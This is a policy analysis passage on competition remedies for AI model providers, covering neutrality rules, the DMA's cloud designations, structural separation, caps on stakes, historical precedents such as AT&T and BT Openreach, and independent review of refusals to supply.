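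Cloud computing may offer a more direct route. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Both sell access to other companies' models, including OpenAI's on Azure. If the Commission treats those models as part of the cloud service, the DMA will bar Amazon and Microsoft from using their model customers' private data to compete with them. But the DMA's duty to offer fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so it still wouldn't govern token prices or rate limits.

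The companies have six months to comply. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Ribera promised more investigations into AI and the cloud and said the Commission was considering whether to extend the DMA's interoperability rules to cloud services.

In the United States, neutrality for AI models was still only a proposal when Ramzanali and Wheeler wrote in May 2026. The AI bills that drew attention in Congress that autumn addressed other issues. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Senate bills on safety, a kill switch and a ban on superintelligence, none with a date for a vote. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

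Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to act, though they also mention an FTC rule, a court order in an antitrust case and voluntary commitments. The history of net neutrality, the equivalent rule for internet providers, supports their preference. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 an appeals court struck them down because the agency lacked the legal authority to impose them. California's own law, passed in 2018, survived a court challenge, so a state could also adopt neutrality rules for AI before Congress does.

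### Whether competition makes the rule unnecessary

*Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre, argues that rules written now would misjudge a quickly changing market. The paper mainly discusses assistants built into products such as WhatsApp and Chrome, but much of its reasoning also applies to API access. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026. Meta's assistant still had less than 1%, even though it was available to WhatsApp's enormous user base. ICLE concludes that leadership is too unstable for regulators to assume lasting power, and that a ban on integration could weaken companies trying to catch up.

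The evidence on Meta shows that owning a popular platform doesn't guarantee success in AI, but it is weaker evidence on whether a coding start-up can do without its model supplier. API customers also switch suppliers, but mostly among three companies that all sell applications. Competition protects customers that can switch, and that protection is weakest for a product built around one model's strengths, the case that the first condition of Neutral Inference is meant to identify.

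ICLE also cites Judge Amit Mehta, who refused to bar Google from favouring its Gemini models in Chrome as a remedy in the government's search case. Mehta wrote that self-preferencing is "precisely how the emerging—and highly competitive—GenAI marketplace operates". That is a good reason not to restrict Google alone, since the ban would have "set Google apart from its competitors", but a neutrality law would bind those competitors too.

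Some opponents accept that harm is possible but would leave it to existing competition law. *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'* (Peters, 2026) presents a study for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, that takes this position. The WhatsApp order, which took less than eight months, supports this view where a company is dominant. Competition law probably would not have helped Windsurf in either Europe or the United States.

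### Investment, capacity and distillation

Training a leading model is expensive, and providers may invest less if they must share it on equal terms. The earlier double-markup example suggests that a moderate rule need not cost them much. Demand is again P = 100 - Q, but running the application now costs 10 per unit. An integrated monopolist would charge 55, sell 45 units and earn 45 on each, or 2,025 in total. If a neutrality rule requires it to leave room for equally efficient competitors, it can charge everyone 45 for model access. Outsiders can then cover their costs by selling at 55, and the provider still earns 45 per unit, whoever makes the sale.

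The rule costs the provider money when the provider profits from charging different customers different prices, as Anthropic may do with its subscriptions, or from weakening a future competitor. The rule is meant to eliminate the profit from weakening competitors. But losing the profit from price differences could reduce investment or lead to smaller allowances for subscribers.

Evidence from real neutrality rules is incomplete. The cable television study by Crawford and colleagues found slightly larger gains with access rules than without them, but it left out investment, the main issue in dispute here.

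Capacity limits are a more practical objection, because some requests have to wait when the servers are full. Suppose a provider can serve 80 units of demand when its own application wants 40 and outsiders want 60. If it serves itself first, outsiders get 40, a third less than they want. If it cuts everyone by a fifth, its application gets 32 and outsiders get 48. The draft allows tiers at different prices, so a provider could also sell priority to anyone willing to pay. That wouldn't restrain the provider, because whatever its own application pays comes back to it. Proportional cuts are therefore a better rule for shortages, even though they may delay an urgent request to serve a trivial one.

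Distillation is the hardest objection to answer. The draft lets a provider refuse a lab controlled by a foreign adversary, but doesn't clearly let it refuse an American competitor. The security exception might not help, because breaking a contract isn't necessarily "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal". Providers could put the same limits on reusing outputs in every contract and cut off customers who break them. Refusal would then depend on conduct instead of ownership, but providers would have to be able to detect the breach, and OpenAI couldn't have seen what SpaceX did with Cursor's records. The law could let providers require an independent inspection of how a customer that trains its own models stores and uses their outputs. But even a lab that had done nothing wrong would then have to show an inspector some of its training records to keep buying from a competitor.

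## Structural separation, divestment and internal barriers

A neutrality rule governs how a provider treats its customers but doesn't remove its incentive to treat some of them badly. Structural remedies change the company, either by keeping people with a stake in a decision from taking part in it or by removing the stake. The table lists these remedies from mildest to most severe.

| Remedy | What a model provider would have to do | Bias it would reduce |
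|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and recusal | Publish its own and its executives' stakes in customers, and keep conflicted people out of decisions | An executive's personal interest |
| Internal barriers | Keep customers' data and capacity decisions away from its product teams | Copying, and favours that product staff arrange |
| Functional separation | Run the model as a distinct unit that serves in-house and outside applications on equal terms | Earlier releases, faster service and better prices for its own products |
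| Limits on stakes | Hold only a small share of any customer, and deal with it at arm's length | Favouritism towards investees |
| Divestment | Sell a particular application or stake | The motive to favour that business |
| Ban on owning applications | Sell every application and launch no new ones | Any motive that comes from owning applications |

### Registers, recusal and internal walls

If OpenAI had to publish a register of such stakes, Harvey's competitors would know when to ask whether Harvey was getting a better deal. But publishing a conflict doesn't weaken it, and may make people feel freer to act on it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who could see it better. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high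 guesses suggested about $20, and about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. The guessers didn't discount the advice nearly enough. However, the participants were students playing for small sums, and developers who read a register can line up a second supplier, an option the guessers didn't have.

Recusal does more, provided the conflicted person leaves before bargaining starts and the replacement doesn't share the conflict. OpenAI's dealings with Reddit and Helion each fell short on one of these conditions.

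Internal barriers apply to staff as well as executives. A provider could store customers' prompts and token volumes where its product teams can't read them. It could also let people whose bonuses don't depend on its applications decide who gets servers and early access. Amazon had a policy against using individual sellers' data before the European Commission intervened, but in 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had found ways around it.

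The best-studied internal barrier is the one between research and investment banking on Wall Street. In 2003, ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle accusations that their analysts had recommended shares to please the banks' corporate clients. The banks had to give research and investment banking separate managers and budgets, and stop basing analysts' pay on banking deals. Ohad Kadan and colleagues later found that analysts were no longer more optimistic about their own bank's clients, but were still reluctant to publish a negative view of them. Recommendations also became less informative overall. An AI provider's barrier might be similarly uneven, stopping an investee from getting a model early but leaving staff reluctant to suspend that investee over a safety violation.

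### Separate units under one owner

With functional separation, the Claude Code team would buy tokens from Anthropic's model unit through the same API and at the same prices as Cursor, and would get each new model on the same day. The model unit would have its own managers and accounts, so an auditor could see whether a $200 subscription covers the cost of the tokens it includes.

In its 1980 Computer II decision, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed a strict form of structural separation on AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system. The decision distinguished "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services that process information, such as voicemail. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a subsidiary with its own officers, staff, books and computers, and the subsidiary had to buy transmission on the same public terms as everyone else.

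Requiring separate subsidiaries made favouritism difficult but also made new services expensive to offer. AT&T wanted to build voicemail into its network around 1980, but telephone companies didn't sell it widely until about 1990. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that voicemail was worth about $1.3 billion a year to American consumers by 1994, and blamed regulation for the delay. Hausman often testified for telephone companies, but the FCC had itself concluded by 1986 that separate subsidiaries cost more than they were worth.

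Its next decision, Computer III, replaced the subsidiary requirement with conduct safeguards. A telephone company could run voicemail inside its own network if it gave competitors equally good connections at the same price, announced technical changes in advance and kept proper accounts. Later it would also have to sell its network functions as separate building blocks. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1990. In 1994 it rejected part of the revised version because the FCC had relaxed the building-block requirement without explaining why the remaining safeguards were enough.

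In 1991 Georgia's utility regulator found that Southern Bell had withheld network features its voicemail competitors needed until its own service, MemoryCall, was ready. Southern Bell's staff had also pitched MemoryCall to people who called to arrange a competitor's service. A model provider could similarly withhold a new tool-use feature from competitors until its own agent launches.

Britain chose a middle course in 2005, when BT, the former telephone monopoly, gave the regulator Ofcom legally binding promises to avoid a full competition inquiry. In January 2006 BT moved its local network into a division called Openreach, with its own brand and bonuses tied to its own results. Openreach had to offer BT's retail arm and that arm's competitors the same products at the same prices through the same ordering systems. A board with a majority of independent members monitored compliance.

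Competitors took up the offer quickly, going from a few hundred thousand of BT's lines at the start of 2006 to more than five million three years later, all using their own equipment. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven used local data from across the United Kingdom to measure the effect on consumers. The competitors' entry raised the share of households with broadband only in the early years, but it kept improving quality because they offered faster connections than BT. The study measures the effect of sharing the lines, not of creating Openreach. BT already had a duty to share them, and wholesale prices had fallen sharply just before the split, so not all of the gains can be attributed to Openreach.

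BT still owned Openreach and set its budget, so Openreach still had an incentive to put BT's interests ahead of those of BT's competitors, as Ofcom concluded in 2016. The next year Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had misused a contract term to cut the compensation it owed competitors for late installations. BT then agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company with its own board, but kept the shares. It took Ofcom eleven years and a second round of separation to get a result it would accept.

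Equal treatment would be harder to define for an AI provider. Openreach sold much the same copper line for years, and auditors could count the days it took to install one. A lab replaces its models every few months, and the researchers who train the next model may work closely with the team that builds the lab's coding agent. If they train the model on that agent's tools, Cursor could get the same model on the same day, but it might work less well with Cursor's software.

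### Caps on stakes and dealings

American banking law restricts a bank's dealings with its affiliates, meaning companies under the same ownership. Under section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, a bank's loans to and certain other dealings with any one affiliate can't exceed 10% of the bank's capital, or 20% for all affiliates together. Section 23B, added in 1987, requires terms at least as good for the bank as it would get from an unrelated company.

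The banking rules are meant to protect banks and their depositors, not competing businesses, but an AI version would be easy to write. Under it, OpenAI could sell to Harvey only on terms it would offer a law start-up in which it had no interest, and could give companies in which it had an interest no more than a fixed share of scarce capacity. The rule could also cover companies in which only an executive has invested, such as Retro, in which Altman has a stake.

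Exceptions weaken the limits on a bank's dealings with its affiliates. In August 2007, early in the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve let Citibank and Bank of America each channel up to $25 billion through their brokerage affiliates, far above the normal limits. The legal scholar Saule Omarova found that the Federal Reserve had granted many such exemptions, which relaxed the limits when banks most wanted to exceed them. An AI provider would presumably ask for exceptions during a shortage of computing capacity, when favouring its own applications costs it least.

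Another approach is to cap the provider's stake in an application company. A bank's parent company, for example, can generally hold up to 5% of the voting shares of an ordinary business. In the earlier calculation, a 5% stake gave a provider almost no reason to cut off an investee's competitor, but enough reason to serve the investee first when servers were full. A 5% cap would therefore need to be paired with a rule on how the provider allocates scarce capacity.

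In December 2018, India's government announced that online marketplaces with foreign investors could no longer host sellers in which the marketplace or its group companies held equity, or sellers that bought more than 25% of their stock from the marketplace's group. The rule took effect on February 1, 2019.

Amazon owned 49% of the parent of Cloudtail, one of its largest Indian sellers. Cloudtail's products disappeared from the site on February 1 and returned within about a week, after Amazon cut its stake to 24%. That was just below the 26% of voting rights at which Indian rules treat two companies as members of one group. Amazon did the same with another big seller, Appario. Reuters reported in 2021, citing internal Amazon documents, that the two sellers accounted for about 35% of the site's sales in early 2019. Amazon said it treated all sellers fairly, and announced in 2021 that it would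 end the Cloudtail venture.

Flipkart, which Walmart controls, relied less on shareholdings. Its favoured sellers bought their stock from its wholesale arm, so the 25% limit mattered more. According to Indian press reports, Flipkart put other wholesalers between its wholesale arm and these sellers. Investigators for India's competition authority reported in 2024 that both marketplaces had continued to favour selected sellers. The companies denied wrongdoing.

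AI providers already have ties that a cap on shareholdings would not cover. Google apparently took no shares in Character.AI when it paid for the company's technology and staff, and OpenAI didn't own its first Startup Fund. A workable limit would have to count credits, licence payments, revenue-sharing deals and money from affiliated funds.

### Breaking up AT&T, and failing to break up Microsoft

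The US government sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of using its local networks to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones in January 1984, and kept long distance, manufacturing and Bell Labs. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and couldn't sell long-distance or information services or make equipment.

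The remedy achieved its main aim, since AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s. But Judge Harold Greene, who supervised the settlement, spent more than a decade ruling on requests for exceptions. He lifted the ban on information services in 1991, and Congress replaced the rest of the settlement in 1996. One of the regional companies, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

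In June 2000, a court ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for everything else, which would have separated a software platform from its applications. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, partly because the trial judge had never held a hearing on the remedy. The government then settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

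The nearest AI example came from the government's search case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. That November, the Justice Department proposed remedies, one of which would have barred Google from owning any interest in a rival search company or a rival AI product that answers questions. Google would have had to sell its stake in Anthropic.

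Nover, in *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI*, put that stake at 10%, for which Google had paid $3 billion. The New York Times, citing court filings, put it at 14% in March 2025 and reported that Google had no voting rights or board seat.

ITIF (2024), a Washington technology think tank that opposes break-ups, objected that owning shares in an AI company isn't the exclusive dealing that Mehta had found illegal. Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage, according to Godoy of Reuters. Anthropic had obvious reasons to say so, and a sale wouldn't have taken back money it had already received. But young labs constantly need new capital, and a rule that removed one of Anthropic's richest backers could have left developers with fewer strong labs to choose from.

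The government dropped the demand on March 7, saying in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that a ban could cause "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It still worried that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice instead. Google would have had to report any new stake in a company with a generative AI product at least 30 days before buying it, and hand over its internal plans for the deal. If the government asked for more information, Google would have had to wait another 30 days after supplying it.

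ITIF's *Breakdown, Not Breakup* (2025) reports that Mehta refused the notice requirement in September 2025 because possible future harm to competition wasn't a good enough reason to restrict such deals. Ordinary merger reporting still applies. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He applied a stricter test to break-ups than to rules of conduct, asking whether the company would have kept its monopoly without the illegal behaviour. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) quotes his explanation that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case", since chatbots had begun to threaten search on their own.

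The final judgment, issued on December 5, 2025, restricts Google's distribution deals for AI products as well as search (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). It also requires Google to share some search data and results with qualified competitors, and Mehta expected OpenAI to qualify easily. The court thus tried to help rival AI companies by giving them access to this data, while leaving Google's investments alone.

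Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly ruling, while the government objects that Google is still allowed to share search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. A reversal on revenue sharing wouldn't by itself affect Google's AI stakes.

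Another federal judge has since refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American enforcers have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time. A court would be even less likely to make Anthropic sell Claude Code, since no court has found that Anthropic has a monopoly. Congress would have to mandate any separation of models from applications.

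### The argument for a clean break

Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), published two years before she became head of the Federal Trade Commission, is the best-known modern case for a law separating platforms from commerce on them. She argues that a dominant platform that competes with its own users has a conflict of interest, which it can exploit to entrench itself and stifle innovation. Lawmakers used to deal with this by keeping the two businesses apart, and Khan wants them to consider doing so again. Besides fair competition, the lawmakers' aims included resilient systems, diverse media and rules that officials could realistically administer.

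Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, rely heavily on that last aim. Officials enforcing separation only have to find out whether a company is in a forbidden business, while those enforcing neutrality have to work out whether a slow reply was deliberate. Narechania and Sitaraman also think start-ups and their investors would be bolder if the platform couldn't copy or crush them. They warn against waiting, because an industry becomes harder to regulate as it gains political power. Stucke and Ezrachi similarly think markets are much easier to keep open than to reopen.

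Narechania and Sitaraman mainly propose separating cloud computing from the layers above it. That would affect Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which sells cloud services and trains Gemini. It would leave Anthropic free to own Claude Code, since Anthropic doesn't run a public cloud. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further and lists barring foundation model companies from other AI markets as one possible form of separation. Ramzanali and Rajan instead propose neutrality for the model layer.

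Separation has been hard to enforce in the past. Narechania and Sitaraman cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying goods in which they had an interest, apart from timber. It was aimed at railways that owned coal mines and could squeeze independent ones. But in 1909 the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company didn't count as an interest in its coal, so railways could comply by moving their mines into subsidiaries. Later rulings partly closed this loophole. Like Judge Greene's years of exceptions and Amazon's 24% stake, this suggests that separation mostly shifts disputes from how a company behaves to what it owns. Disputes about ownership are still easier for an outsider to follow, because ownership is documented and conduct such as slowing a rival's service usually isn't.

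### Where the model ends

A ban on model providers owning applications would first have to define "application". ChatGPT looks like one, but much of it is a text box in front of a model. Developers using the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs can also have the model search the web or run code on the provider's servers. If those tools count as applications, the provider would have to remove them from the API, and start-ups would have to build their own. If they count as part of the model, a provider could keep its coding agent by turning it into an API feature.

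The FCC had trouble drawing the line between basic and enhanced services. Translating data between two computers' formats counted as enhanced, so a telephone company needed an exemption to do it inside its own network. Judge Mehta faced a similar problem in the Google search case, where the government's definition of a generative AI product covered anything that used generative AI, including features in Gmail and Google Photos. He narrowed it to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. That definition works for a judgment about search, but a rule for model providers would also need to cover coding, legal and medical tools.

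The gains from integration, such as avoiding a double markup, would also shrink, though contracts could preserve some of them. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that integrating chips and cloud computing might be worthwhile, and would leave them together for now. They add that it's hard to distinguish a company's technical arguments for integration from its financial interest in it.

Losing application revenue could also reduce research. A full ban would take ChatGPT, the source of most of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, away from the company. How much revenue a provider loses depends on who replaces it in the applications market. In the earlier double-markup example, a provider that sold only tokens earned as much as an integrated monopolist when many application companies competed at cost, but half as much when a single company with market power ran the application. Coding tools are closer to the competitive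 case. A spun-off ChatGPT would be closer to the single-company case, since it would have an enormous number of users and could bargain hard over the price of tokens or switch to another lab.

The AT&T break-up is a partial test of this, because the local telephone companies had helped pay for Bell Labs out of their revenue. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patenting in fields related to telecommunications rose by about a fifth after the break-up, and that the increase came from companies outside the old Bell System. Research by more companies made up for whatever was lost at Bell Labs. The same might not happen with frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train, but it probably would with the applications built on them.

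### Who would police a separated application

Separation has a clear advantage for enforcing safety. An independent supplier can cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, whereas neither xAI nor X could threaten to leave the other over Grok's images.

But a supplier also has a financial interest in its largest customers. Suppose OpenAI spun off ChatGPT and the new company bought 60% of all OpenAI's tokens. Suspending the new company's access would cost OpenAI more than half its revenue, so OpenAI would hardly ever do it. OpenAI would still be lenient towards ChatGPT, but as a vital customer instead of a sister product. Separation would make enforcement fairer only where no single application brought in that much of the supplier's revenue.

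A separated provider would still see every request, so it could detect abuse and refuse to answer, but it could no longer repair the product. OpenAI could fix the fault that let ChatGPT write erotica for minors because it controlled the whole service, including the account settings that recorded users' ages. It also uses Codex accounts to trace suspicious requests to individuals. After a break-up, it would depend on the application company to verify ages and send user identifiers, as it already does with outside tools. Congress could require this of every application above a certain size. Without such a requirement, separation could easily make enforcement worse.

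Structural separation would also change how providers release risky models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in its own product first, partly because it could monitor users there. A provider with no product of its own would have to start with a few outside customers, and choosing them could be as contentious as Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos. Functional separation would avoid most of these losses, because the same company would still control the application.

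### Independent review of refusals

A lighter option is to let an outsider review a provider's refusals to supply, without changing ownership. British grocery regulation is a close precedent, because supermarkets sell their own brands in competition with their suppliers' products. Under a binding code, the largest chains can stop stocking a supplier's product only if they have a genuine commercial reason, give reasonable notice and explain the decision in writing. The supplier can ask for a review. Since 2013 an independent adjudicator has settled disputes and investigated breaches. In the adjudicator's annual survey, the share of suppliers reporting problems under the code fell from 79% in 2014 to 29% in 2021. Suppliers choose whether to answer, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the fall is large enough to take seriously.

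A model provider would have to give written reasons for refusing, suspending or delaying a customer, and an existing customer would keep its service during a short review unless there was an immediate danger. The reviewer could compare the customer with similar ones, using confidential contracts and usage records that outsiders can't see. In Windsurf's case, it could have asked Anthropic how short capacity was and whether limits on reusing Claude's outputs would have dealt with the worry about OpenAI. The 76 days that OpenAI gave Cursor would have been plenty of time for a review. A security company that failed to get Mythos could have found out whether this was because it was unsafe, too small or just late.

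If a provider refuses to supply a customer on safety grounds, whoever reviews the refusal needs technical staff and permission to see sensitive evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise, but it belongs to a government that also buys from these labs and has restricted their exports. Qualifying customers in advance could reduce the number of disputes. Under Mehta's order in the search case, a company that wants Google's data has to meet security standards, accept audits and qualify again every year. If customers of a powerful model qualified in the same way, the reviewer would only have to decide whether the provider had applied the published test.

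Review would miss a slowdown the customer never noticed, and it depends on customers being willing to complain. Grocery suppliers have told the adjudicator that they often keep quiet for fear of losing business, and a developer with one main model supplier would have the same fear. The adjudicator partly gets around this by accepting information in confidence and raising a problem with a supermarket once several suppliers have reported it, so no single supplier stands out. But only a few large coding tools buy from each lab, so a provider could often guess who had complained.
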